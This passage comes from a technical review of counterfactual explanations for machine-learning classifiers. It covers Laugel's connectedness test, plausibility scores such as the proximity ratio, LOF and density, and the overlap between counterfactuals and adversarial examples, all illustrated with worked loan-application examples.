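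| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | k-nearest neighbours | Support vector | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 37% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine | 21% | 15% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Boston | 63% | 62% | 25% | 29% | 44% |
| German credit | 93% | 93% | 92% | 76% | 27% |
| Online news | 85% | 86% | 68% | 72% | 57% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 61% | 73% | 50% | 36% |
| Average | 63% | 54% | 46% | 39% | 29% |

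The two methods that combine trees do worst on average. Laugel suspects that combining the trees causes this, and the way trees work supports the suspicion. A single decision tree has no unsupported regions, because it gives each of its boxes the majority class of the training cases inside, and so predicts at least some of those cases correctly. This is no longer guaranteed when a forest adds up the votes of several trees.

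The share of exposed cases is a weak indicator of the size of the regions. On the German credit data, 76% of cases were exposed under the support vector classifier and 93% under the forest, but the mean $R$ was 10% for the support vector classifier and 44% for the forest.

Overfitting, where a model follows accidental details of its training data, explains part of the pattern. Laugel varied the maximum depth of the trees in a forest and a setting that controls how tightly a support vector classifier bends around individual cases. On the Boston data, the mean $R$ rose in both models as these settings allowed more overfitting. In a small forest trained on the half-moons data, reducing the maximum depth from 14 to 10 joined an isolated pocket to a supported region.

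A nearest-neighbour model with $k = 1$ gives each point the class of its closest training case. It overfits as much as a model can, but it has no unsupported regions because every region contains the training case that produced it. Raising $k$ reduces the overfitting but can create unsupported regions.

Suppose the approved applicants are at −1 and 1, and the refused ones at −1.2, −1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. With $k = 3$, the model approves an input at 0, because two of its three nearest records are approvals. But it refuses the approved applicant at 1, whose three nearest records are that applicant's own and the two refusals at 1.1 and 1.2. The same happens at −1. The model approves only inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where the training data contain no applicants.

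The data do not show a clean trade-off between accuracy and exposure, although Laugel expects a link because naive Bayes has the lowest exposure and tends to predict less well. On the German credit data, naive Bayes was slightly more accurate than the support vector classifier (0.66 against 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and its exposure was about a third as high. Each classifier also has the same accuracy score on half-moons as on wine, which looks like a copying error.

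The thesis also tests the generators on two more datasets, and the results are worse than in the conference paper. For at-risk cases in the online news data, which describe articles by 58 features, 30% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified, compared with 46% for HCLS and 77% for LORE. On the German credit data, the figures were 59%, 65% and 100%. The figure for Growing Spheres on recidivism fell from 94% in the paper to 70% in the thesis, but its results on half-moons and on the Boston forest stayed the same.

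Although HCLS is designed to find counterfactuals with confident predictions, more than half of those it generated on the news data were unjustified. A model can evidently be confident in a region that the training data do not support, so a bank cannot rely on a high approval score to show that a counterfactual is justified.

Laugel and colleagues concluded that methods can reduce the risk by moving farther from the query. The averages in the thesis are consistent with this. Growing Spheres had the shortest average distance, 0.90, and 62% of its counterfactuals were justified, compared with 74% for HCLS at a distance of 1.38 and 91% for LORE at 1.46. The pattern is less regular within single datasets. On the Boston data, HCLS moved more than twice as far as Growing Spheres, but its share of justified counterfactuals was only two percentage points higher, while on half-moons it moved slightly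 less far and its share was sixteen points higher. There are only three methods, and they differ in much besides distance, so something else could explain the averages. LORE, for instance, may do well because a small tree fitted to sampled points tends to smooth over small pockets.

### What a path does not show

The definition sets no limit on the length of the path, so one training case can support counterfactuals at any distance. Logistic regression, for example, has no unsupported regions, so a counterfactual passes the test as long as the model correctly classifies at least one training case of the same class.

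Suppose a bank uses such a model and approves an applicant if income in thousands of pounds, minus 40 for each missed payment, is at least 30. If only income can change, an applicant with an income of £25,000 and 12 missed payments would need an income of £510,000 to be approved. This counterfactual is justified because the model approves every point on the straight line between it and a real customer with an income of £35,000 and no missed payments. Detecting that it is implausible requires a measure of how close it is to the data, for which Laugel and colleagues have a separate score.

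Testing for connectedness also misses differences between linear classifiers. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) examines systems in which a pretrained network converts each input into a list of numbers and a linear classifier then assigns the class. Replacing only the classifier changed which counterfactuals a search could find and how well the surrounding data supported them, but barely changed accuracy. A linear classifier gives each class a single connected region in the space of these numbers, so the path test would give the same result for every classifier.

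The verdict can also depend on a single record. In the one-feature example, adding one approved applicant at 3.5 would turn every counterfactual between 3 and 4 from unjustified to justified, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. A record entered by mistake would have the same effect.

However, an unjustified counterfactual is not necessarily wrong. The model does approve the input at 3, so an applicant who got there would receive the loan as long as the bank kept using that model. The approval may even be correct, since models are meant to generalize to new inputs. The procedures do not check this, because they never compare the predicted class with a true outcome. Laugel makes a related point about Growing Spheres, which is meant to explain the classifier's decision, not the reality that the classifier approximates. A counterfactual in an unsupported region may be the most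 useful kind for a developer who wants to find a model's faults, and the thesis proposes debugging as one use for the test.

### The step length and the number of features

The results depend on ε and on $n$, the number of sampled points. If ε is too large, a chain can jump from a pocket to a supported region, and the procedure misses the fault. If ε is too small for the sample, a connected region appears split, and the procedure reports faults that do not exist.

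Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any point in the sample and its nearest neighbour. One stray point can make ε far too large, so they repeat the procedure ten times per query and average the scores.

This rule ensures that every point has a neighbour within ε, but not that a whole region is connected. In the one-feature example, it would give an ε of roughly 0.03 or 0.04. The hundred or so points between 7 and 8 would usually have a few gaps wider than that. The procedure would then split this supported stretch into pieces, count only the piece next to the applicant at 8 as justified, and report an $R$ well above 0.5. The example used an ε of 0.1 to avoid this. With two features the rule seems to work, since it produced no false alarms on half-moons for the support vector classifier or naive Bayes.

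They choose $n$ by increasing it until $R$ stops changing. Laugel shows $R$ levelling off for four half-moons cases, which have two features, and warns that the number of points required grows exponentially with the number of features. The thesis also keeps $n$ constant as the layers widen, so the sample gets sparser the farther out a chain extends.

The geometry of a ball makes the difficulty worse. The share of a ball's volume within a fraction $q$ of its radius is $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of features. For the 58 features of the news data, half of all uniformly drawn points lie in the outermost 1.2% of the radius, because $0.988^{58} \approx 0.5$. The chance that a point falls within half the radius is 1 in $2^{58}$, or about 1 in 290 quadrillion. A search for the smallest change explores this inner region, so the procedure mostly samples away from where the counterfactual is likely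 to be.

The steps in a chain also get longer. By a rough calculation, if the procedure drew 10,000 points in 58 dimensions, a typical point's nearest neighbour would be about a full radius away. A chain with steps that long can cross almost any gap between regions. The high exposure on the news data may be real, but it is much less certain than the figure for half-moons.

A linear classifier would be a good control, because any unsupported region the procedure found for it would have to be a sampling error. Laugel gives logistic regression a score of zero by construction and leaves it out of the results table.

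For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Laugel replaced the procedure with a simpler one that draws a straight line from the altered image to the nearest correctly predicted training image of the same class and submits 10,000 points along it to the model. If the prediction never changes, the image counts as justified. Adversarial examples passed this check. If the line crosses the boundary, the image may still be justified, because a curved path might connect the two images without crossing it.

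Both procedures also need numerical features, because there is no continuous path from "tenant" to "homeowner". Laugel therefore removed all categorical features from the data before running the tests, so the German credit results come from loan applications without those features.

### Using the test elsewhere, and who can run it

Other researchers soon adapted connectedness. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) scores it as yes or no and includes it in "counterfactual faithfulness", a term the paper uses for closeness to the data rather than to what the model has learned.

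*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) turns the test of one counterfactual into a condition on the classifier. Roughly, a model gives good counterfactual explanations for a query only if every possible counterfactual for that query has a path to a real case of the same class. If the sampling is reliable, the forest trained on the recidivism data would fail this demanding standard for at least 81% of defendants.

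*CARE* (2021) includes connectedness in its search for counterfactuals. Running DBSCAN for every candidate would take too long, so the method clusters the correctly predicted training cases once and checks whether each candidate fits into one of the clusters. This changes what the score measures, because the chain now runs through real records and the method no longer checks the model's predictions in the gaps between them. A candidate can fail because the data are sparse, even if the model's prediction never changes along the way.

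Speed matters less for the original procedures because Laugel and colleagues offer them as diagnostic tools, not as a way to produce explanations. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with $n^2$ times the number of training cases in the other class. In practice, most queries needed fewer than ten layers, even with thousands of such cases.

A harder limit is that the test requires access to the training data. A bank can run it on its own model, but a refused applicant or an auditor who can only submit inputs cannot. In the one-feature example, they would see the model approve both 3.5 and 7.5, but could not tell from its answers that only one of these approvals is supported by data on past applicants.

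## Scoring how far a counterfactual lies from real cases

The counterfactual requiring the applicant to have an income of £510,000 passes the path test because the path can be any length. Laugel and colleagues therefore proposed a separate score in their workshop paper on post-hoc counterfactuals. The score compares a counterfactual's distance from the data with the spacing between data points.

### The proximity ratio

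Let $e$ be the counterfactual, $X'$ the training cases that the model correctly assigns to the class of $e$, and $a_0$ the member of $X'$ nearest to $e$. The proximity ratio is

$$P(e) = \frac{d(e, a_0)}{\min_{x_i \in X',\, x_i \neq a_0} d(a_0, x_i)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the counterfactual is as far from its nearest neighbour as that neighbour is from its own nearest neighbour. The iris results mentioned earlier, 0.82 for a Growing Spheres counterfactual and 12.98 for an HCLS one, are values of this ratio. For HCLS, 39 of the 45 test flowers (86.7%) scored below 3, and some of the other six scored about 14. Laugel and colleagues don't give this breakdown for Growing Spheres, so the comparison between the two methods is based on a single flower.

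To see how the ratio behaves, suppose a model correctly approves six applicants with incomes of 40, 41, 42, 100, 110 and 120 thousand pounds. The last column of the table gives a related score, the local outlier factor.

| Counterfactual income | Nearest approved applicant | Distance | Proximity ratio | Local outlier factor ($k = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42 | 3 | 3 | 2.04 |
| 70 | 42 | 28 | 28 | 16.6 |
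| 72 | 100 | 28 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| 123 | 120 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 3 | 2.04 |

The counterfactual at £45,000 is £3,000 away from the applicant at £42,000, whose own nearest neighbour is £1,000 away, so the ratio is 3. The counterfactual at £123,000 is also £3,000 away from a real applicant, but incomes in that group are £10,000 apart, so the ratio is 0.3. The difference in ratios is reasonable because a £3,000 gap is more unusual among people who earn almost the same.

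The ratio is less reasonable in the empty stretch between the groups. Incomes of 70 and 72 are equally far from the nearest real applicant, yet the ratio falls from 28 to 2.8 because the nearest neighbour changes. An isolated record causes a worse error: if the bank had also approved someone on 300, a counterfactual at 250 would score 50/180, or 0.28, and look safer than the one at 45. Duplicates cause the opposite problem, because if two approved applicants have identical records, the denominator is zero and any counterfactual near them gets an infinite ratio.

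### Neighbour distances and the local outlier factor

A simpler score is the distance to the nearest real case, which *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses to measure plausibility. Averaging over several neighbours makes the score less dependent on one record. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) averages over the $k$ nearest training cases, and *CONFEX* (2025) averages over the closest 10% of cases in the target class.

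The score depends on which real cases count as neighbours. A counterfactual that barely differs from the query will usually be close to real cases of the query's own class. If those cases count, a counterfactual can score well just for changing little, even when no real case in the target class resembles it.

Normalization can also cancel out the distance a score is meant to measure, as it does in the formula printed in *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025). The formula subtracts the smallest of the $k$ distances from each one and divides by the gap between the smallest and the largest. With $k = 3$, counterfactuals with incomes of 45 and 60 both have the applicants at 40, 41 and 42 as neighbours. The distances are 3, 4 and 5 for the first and 18, 19 and 20 for the second, but both counterfactuals score 0.5.

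The local outlier factor (LOF) is a standard outlier measure that, like the proximity ratio, takes local spacing into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each real case $z$, find its $k$-distance, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. Define the reachability distance from $x$ to $z$ as the larger of $d(x, z)$ and the $k$-distance of $z$. This stops very small gaps from dominating the result.
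3. Average the reachability distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(x)$. The inverse of this average is the local reachability density, $\mathrm{lrd}(x)$.
4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density of $x$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(z)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)}$$

For the counterfactual at 45, with $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours are 42 and 41. The reachability distances are 3 and 4, which average 3.5, so the counterfactual's density is 1/3.5. The neighbours' densities are 1/1.5 and 1/2, which average 0.583. The LOF is this average divided by the counterfactual's density, or 0.583 × 3.5 = 2.04. With $k = 1$, the LOF equals the proximity ratio, except that any ratio below 1 becomes 1.

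Papers use different LOF cutoffs. *ElliCE* (2026) treats values above 1 as a sign that a point lies in a sparse region, while *ACE* (2025) discards candidates with values of 1.5 or above. *ACE*'s cutoff appears as −1.5 because the software it uses reverses the sign. In the example, the real applicant at 41 is in the middle of a group but has an LOF of 1.33, and so would be rejected at a cutoff of 1 but not at 1.5.

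The LOF score can also jump as a point moves and its set of neighbours changes. *DCFO* (2025), a method that finds the changes needed to make an outlier normal by this measure, had to handle these jumps. Moving an outlier straight to the nearest normal case did not always stop it from being flagged, because LOF also depends on the density around the neighbours.

A method can have a good mean LOF and still produce many outliers. *FCx* reports both figures for each method. On the Adult data, which describe people in a US census, C-CHVAE had a mean of 16.14 and 57 outliers, while FACE had a much better mean of 2.34 but 80 outliers. On a newer census dataset, a third method had a nearly perfect mean of 1.03 and 420 outliers.

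The definition in *FCx* has a more basic problem, because it compares counterfactuals with one another instead of with real cases. If a method put all its counterfactuals close together in a region that contains no real cases, they could still score about 1.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. After training on real cases, it tends to rebuild similar cases well and unusual ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the counterfactual and its rebuilt version:

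$$r(x') = \lVert x' - g(h(x')) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ compresses the input and $g$ rebuilds it. CEM, one of the methods in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, uses autoencoders to check whether its altered inputs are plausible.

In the two-feature loan example, income and spending have a correlation of 0.9, so the best one-number linear code is their average, and the rebuilt applicant has that average for both features. The nearest flip, at (−0.2, −1.4), is rebuilt as (−0.8, −0.8), with an error of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The mean error for real applicants is 0.1, so the score correctly flags this combination as unusual.

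But the autoencoder reproduces an applicant at (10, 10), ten standard deviations above average in both features, with zero error. It has learned that income and spending rise together, but not how high they go. If the code had two numbers for the two features, the network could copy every input perfectly and would never flag anything.

### Density within the target class

A density estimate measures how concentrated real cases are around a point. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, were early in using one to keep counterfactuals plausible. The estimate can describe the whole dataset or only the target class, and the two can give opposite verdicts. With two classes, the overall density is a weighted sum:

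$$p(x) = \pi_0\, p(x \mid 0) + \pi_1\, p(x \mid 1)$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of the classes. Suppose a bank refuses 90% of applicants, whose incomes average £20,000, and approves 10%, whose incomes average £50,000. Both groups have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £5,000. A fault in the model leads it to approve an income of £27,000. The overall density there is 3.4 times as high as at £50,000, because so many refused applicants earn about that much. Among approved applicants alone, the density at £27,000 is about 1/39,000 of the density at £50,000.

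Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, reject overall density for this reason. They warn that it can lead to trivial or adversarial solutions in regions that belong to the original class. The usual alternative, as in *Unifying Perspectives* (2024), is to require a minimum density within the target class $y'$:

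$$p(x' \mid y') \ge \delta$$

Kernel density estimation approximates this density by placing a small bump on every real case and adding up the bumps. A Gaussian mixture fits a few large bell curves instead. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation from the data to a simple bell curve. Its estimate at a point is the bell curve's density at the transformed point, corrected for how much the transformation stretches space there. *Unifying Perspectives* favors flows because they can handle many features and do not assume a particular shape for the density.

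The user chooses $\delta$, but a density is not a probability, and its value depends on the units of the data. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies the density by 1,000. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, Wachter's method reached an average log-density of 8.50 on tasks that predict a number, which corresponds to a density of about 4,900. That figure can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of real cases in the same data. A cutoff based on a percentile is easier to interpret, such as one that 95% of real approved applicants would pass.

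The score also depends on whether the classes come from the model's predictions or the true labels. Furman and colleagues fit their densities to the classes that the model predicts. If the model wrongly approves a group of people whom the bank refused, those people count as approved, and a counterfactual close to them looks typical of the target class. Laugel and colleagues avoid this by using only correctly predicted cases.

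### Separating lack of data from class overlap

A counterfactual can have a high density in the target class and still be ambiguous, because the other class may be just as common there. Sokol and colleagues distinguish this from a lack of data by training several models and comparing their predictions. If $h_i(x)$ is the set of class probabilities from model $i$, and there are $z$ models, they define

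$$TU = \mathrm{ENT}\!\left(\frac{1}{z}\sum_{i=1}^{z} h_i(x)\right), \qquad AU = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{i=1}^{z} \mathrm{ENT}(h_i(x)), \qquad EU = TU - AU$$

ENT is the Shannon entropy, which is 0 when a prediction assigns one class a probability of 1, and 1 bit when there are two equally likely classes. Total uncertainty, $TU$, is the entropy of the models' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty, $AU$, is high when each model's prediction is uncertain, typically because the classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty, $EU$, is high when the models' predictions differ, typically because data are sparse. The table shows the results for two models.

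| Probability of approval from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows both have an average prediction of 50%, so they can't be distinguished by the average alone. Sokol and colleagues treat a counterfactual as plausible if its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. They see it as an advantage that this criterion does not rule out a case just because nobody has seen one like it.

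This only works if the models disagree where data are lacking. As Sokol and colleagues point out, linear models become more certain the farther a point lies from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. Several linear models trained on similar loan records would probably all approve the applicant on £510,000 with near certainty. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses a simpler check of the same kind, the oracle score, which records whether two independently trained classifiers both assign the counterfactual to the target class. This score also misses any fault that both classifiers share.

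### How far the scores agree

The best recent evidence on how well density scores agree comes from Tan and colleagues, who train a network to tell real cases from random noise and derive a score from its output. They compared this score with six standard ones on four datasets, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The 24 correlations average 0.49 and range from 0.13 to 0.82. This agreement is too weak for one score to replace another, though Tan and colleagues call it meaningful. They also measured it on real test cases, whereas counterfactuals can lie much farther out, where there is less data to base the estimates on.

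Density and uncertainty agree even less. The correlation between low density and disagreement among seven different classifiers was only 0.19 to 0.24, although the classifiers disagreed 1.6 to 2.0 times as much in the least dense fifth of cases as in the densest fifth. Sokol and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The counterfactuals they generated using uncertainty alone scored poorly on plausibility, measured as distance to the nearest real case, and adding distance to the objective improved the results markedly. They attribute the poor scores to the metric's dependence on distance, but their experiments include no independent measure of plausibility to test this explanation.

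The choice of score can determine which method ranks highest in a comparison. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, PPCEF and CCHVAE score better on density, while SACE, which is based on Keane and Smyth's idea of adapting real cases, scores better on LOF.

PPCEF also has an advantage because it searches for counterfactuals with high density under a normalizing flow, and the benchmark measures density with a normalizing flow. Furman and colleagues justify their choice of flow by citing the paper that introduced PPCEF, and two of that paper's authors also worked on the benchmark. This overlap doesn't explain the whole result, since CCHVAE uses a different kind of model and also did well. But PPCEF's high density partly reflects the success of its search, and is only weak evidence that people would find its counterfactuals realistic.

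The same circularity appears in other papers. *FCx* uses LOF both to train its generator and to evaluate the results, and *GradCFA* includes a plausibility term in its objective and then compares methods on plausibility. Sokol and colleagues warn that using one flawed distance for both purposes can give highly misleading results. Evaluating with a different score partly helps. *CONFEX* reports LOF and the distance to the target class, but both depend on the chosen distance measure.

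### Categories and large numbers of features

Every distance-based score needs a way to compare categories. Sokol and colleagues average the MAD-scaled changes in the numerical features, then take the mean of that result and the share of categorical features that differ. If a dataset has only one categorical feature, that feature carries half the weight. Every change of category also counts the same, so moving from "nurse" to "midwife" is as large a step as moving from "nurse" to "pilot". In their experiments, Sokol and colleagues avoided the issue by removing all non-continuous features.

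Density models need continuous inputs, so Furman and colleagues convert categories into continuous values before fitting their flows. Tan and colleagues place the categories of each feature at equal intervals around a circle. With twelve occupations, neighbours on the circle are 0.52 apart and opposites are 2 apart. If the occupations are in alphabetical order, those next to each other in the list count as the most similar.

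Large numbers of features make thresholds fragile. Tan and colleagues draw their noise from a box whose sides have length $2C$, and a point counts as supported if its density exceeds

$$\frac{\tau}{(2C)^m}$$

where $\tau$ is the ratio of noise samples to real ones and $m$ is the number of features. They set $C$ at 1.2 times the largest standardized value in the training data. In their home-loan dataset, which has 23 features, a single extreme record that doubled this value would in theory lower the threshold by a factor of $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million.

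Tan and colleagues suggest keeping only the most predictive features, but warn that this can hide broken relationships between features. For example, a counterfactual for a water sample might change the pH a great deal but leave the conductivity unchanged. If the developers had dropped conductivity because it didn't help prediction, no score could detect the mismatch. *FCx* calculates LOF on an autoencoder's codes because density methods work better with fewer dimensions. However, its codes have as many dimensions as the dataset has features, so the benefit is doubtful.

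### Real people who fail the test

A score that rejects strange counterfactuals may also reject unusual people. Suppose 98% of a bank's approved applicants are employed, with incomes around £50,000, and 2% are retired, with large savings and incomes around £20,000. Incomes in both groups have a standard deviation of £5,000. The density of incomes at the centre of the retired group is 1/49 of that at the centre of the employed group. If the bank sets a density cutoff that 95% of approved applicants pass, the 5% who fail will include nearly every retired applicant and about 3% of the employed ones.

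The most useful counterfactual for a refused pensioner might be a slightly wealthier pensioner, but this density cutoff would rule it out, and the search would have to suggest something closer to a salaried worker. *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2024) raises the same concern about ethnicity. If a model uses ethnicity as a feature, density may be higher around the majority, and minorities may get worse explanations.

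Other scores treat the pensioners differently. The proximity ratio would usually accept a counterfactual close to one of them, since a single neighbour is enough. If $k$ is smaller than the group, LOF compares pensioners with other pensioners and can give a score near 1. With a larger $k$, some of the neighbours come from the much denser employed group, and the score rises. Epistemic uncertainty could be high or low, depending on whether the models' predictions agree for a group with so few records.

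Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some meaningful cases are rare and some groups have little historical data, and they recommend reporting results separately for rare cases and relevant subgroups. A bank could do this before it generates any counterfactuals, by scoring real approved applicants held out from training and measuring what share of each group fails the plausibility check.

Passing has limits too. Asemota and Hooker point out that closeness to real data shows only that somebody could be in that position, not that this particular person could get there. They propose comparing the suggested change with changes that real people have made. If $D_i$ is the change in person $i$'s features between two dates, their score is the average distance from the suggested change to the $s$ most similar observed ones:

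$$L(x, e) = \min_{|I| = s} \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in I} \lVert (e - x) - D_i \rVert$$

This could rule out advice to both change profession and stay longer in one's current job, even if the resulting applicant would look ordinary. It requires records of the same people over time, and these records do not show whether people made the changes on purpose.

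## Where counterfactual explanations meet adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker finds one by holding the model fixed and searching for a small change that moves its output to a chosen target. Counterfactual methods search the same way, and both can minimize the same sum of a distance and a weighted prediction term. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". A counterfactual given to a refused applicant may therefore reflect an error in the bank's model instead of a reason for the refusal.

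*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant who could get a loan by earning €5,000 more and having one fewer loan. She could also get it by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank probably won't check.

A simplified version shows how one search can return either answer. Suppose the bank approves an application if the salary in thousands of euros plus twice the number of pets is at least 40. The applicant earns €36,000 and has no pets. If the MADs are €10,000 for salary and one for pets, a raise of €4,000 adds 0.4 to the distance and two pets add 2, so the search returns the raise. An attacker who would have to forge payslips might weight salary changes 100 times as heavily. The raise then adds 40 to the distance, so the search returns the two pets, even though the model and the objective are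 the same.

### Freiesleben's argument

Other researchers had tried to separate the two by their aims, by whether the change is displayed or hidden, or by the type of data. Freiesleben rejects all three. An attacker may want a realistic input because it attracts less attention, and a customer may want an explanation in order to cheat. Researchers also attack tabular models and make counterfactuals for images. A definition, on this view, should not depend on what the user intends. The main argument has four steps:

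1. An adversarial example must be misclassified, because an input that the model gets right fools nobody.
2. A counterfactual only has to receive a different prediction, which may be right or wrong.
3. A model that classified every input correctly would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a handwritten 3, its counterfactual might be a similar-looking 9 that really is a 9.
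4. So the two are not the same kind of object, even if one search can find both.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the two can differ, not how often they do in real models, none of which is perfect.

Freiesleben adds a lesser difference in how much closeness matters. A counterfactual must be the nearest input with another prediction, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

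$$\text{counterfactual: } d(x, x') \text{ minimal subject to } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

$$\text{adversarial: } d(x, x') < \varepsilon, \quad f(x') \neq f(x), \quad f(x') \neq y_{\text{true}}(x')$$

If an explanation changes both an applicant's salary and her gender when changing the salary alone would have reversed the decision, she would wrongly conclude that gender played a part. Requiring the nearest input that reverses the decision removes the unnecessary change. Attackers have less reason to stop at the decision boundary, because inputs farther beyond it are more likely to fool other models too.

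Researchers often describe adversarial examples as the counterfactuals that the model misclassifies, as in *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026). Strictly, the definitions only make the two overlap, because a misclassified input that is close but not the nearest is adversarial without being a counterfactual. The definitions also still depend on the user's purpose, because which input is nearest depends on the distance measure, and people choose that measure to suit a purpose, as the example of the applicant with the pets shows.

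### A loan form and an altered photograph

For a loan, the true label is whether the applicant would repay. If the woman who earns €36,000 would default, she would still default after inventing two pets on the form, so the model is wrong to approve it and the form is adversarial. If she would repay, the original refusal was a mistake and approving the form with the pets is correct. The form is then not adversarial, even though she lied on it, because the criterion depends only on whether the model classifies the input correctly. Similarly, if she falsely claims to earn €40,000, the model may be right about the person described on the form even though the bank is deceived.

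It is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe whether an invented applicant repays. Freiesleben accepts that unrealistic inputs may have no true label and does not count them as adversarial. An implausible salary of −£5,000 therefore cannot be adversarial, however confidently the model approves it. Freiesleben suggests that looking for small changes to features with no causal effect on the outcome might avoid the need for labels. Pets are such a feature, but causal models may not suit individual pixels.

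The label is much clearer for a photograph. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) altered a picture of a revolver until a network classified it as a golf ball. The change was almost invisible, and anyone would still call it a revolver. The picture is adversarial, and if no smaller change would have worked, it is also a counterfactual. But it explains very little. Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual *explanation* requires a presentation that people can understand, and two pictures that look the same hardly meet that requirement.

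According to Freiesleben, image searches usually end this way because training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and images of different classes lie far apart. The smallest change that alters the class will therefore probably move an image outside the regions the data occupy. A better distance measure might not help, since any sensible one would treat two nearly identical pictures as close. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and Freiesleben expects sparse changes to leave those dependencies mostly intact. That is somewhat optimistic, because even changing income alone produced an unusual applicant in the earlier loan example.

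### When the algorithms return the same point

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when explanation and attack algorithms agree. They compared Wachter's method, using squared straight-line distance, with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, steps to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the distance plus a penalty, weighted by $c$, that becomes zero once the prediction has changed.

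For a linear score $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$ with the decision boundary at 0, all three methods move the query along the weights $w$:

$$\delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \delta_{\text{CW}} = c\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{Wachter}} = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Here $s$ is the target score. In this version of Wachter's objective, $\lambda$ multiplies the distance instead of the prediction term. The three changes coincide if $s = 0$, $c = -f(x)/\lVert w \rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

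The earlier loan applicant at (−1, −1) scores 1 below the threshold, and the squared length of the weights (1, −0.5) is 1.25. DeepFool therefore moves her by 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the weights, to (−0.2, −1.4). Her counterfactual was the same point, the nearest one that flips the decision.

The paper gives a different condition, $\lambda = \lVert w \rVert^2 / (\lVert w \rVert^2 - 1)$, because its appendix omits a factor of $1/\lambda$. For this applicant, that condition gives $\lambda = 5$. Wachter's method would then move her by only 0.16 times the weights, leaving her score at −0.8 and her application refused. With $\lambda = 0.01$, her score would be −0.008. The main result still holds because the gap can be made as small as one likes.

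The choice of distance matters more. With the MAD-weighted sum that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the counterfactual changes only income and lies at (0, −1), 0.45 away from the point DeepFool finds.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived limits on how far apart the outputs can be. For Wachter's method and DeepFool, the limit is

$$\lVert x_{\text{Wachter}} - x_{\text{DeepFool}} \rVert_p \le \left\lVert \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\right) + \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, I \right\rVert_p \lVert w \rVert_p$$

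where $I$ is the identity matrix and $p$ selects the type of distance. The limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack has the same form, with $-c$ in place of $f(x)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. Both limits are smaller for queries near the decision boundary, but they can be very loose. For the loan applicant with $\lambda = 0.1$, the two points are 0.07 apart in straight-line distance, while the limit is 10.3. As $\lambda$ falls, the points converge but the limit grows without end, because the matrix norm also counts directions in which neither method moves.

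Another pair of methods, C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example (NAE) attack, searches the codes of a generative network, which turns short codes into realistic inputs. C-CHVAE looks for counterfactuals, and NAE looks for adversarial inputs. If both use the same network and may change every feature, their objectives are identical. The distance between their outputs is at most $L(r_C + r_{NAE})$, where $r_C$ and $r_{NAE}$ are their search radii and $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance.

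The experiments used census records of 48,842 people (Adult), records of 10,000 defendants released on bail (COMPAS) and 1,000 German credit applications. No output exceeded its limit, which was certain in advance for linear models. The limits for neural networks rest on a linear approximation and are loose, so staying within them is weak evidence.

A more informative test compared which features each method changed most. For each case, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the changes in the counterfactual and those in the adversarial example. The table gives the average correlations for a small neural network.

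| Attack | COMPAS, Wachter | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, Wachter | Adult, C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
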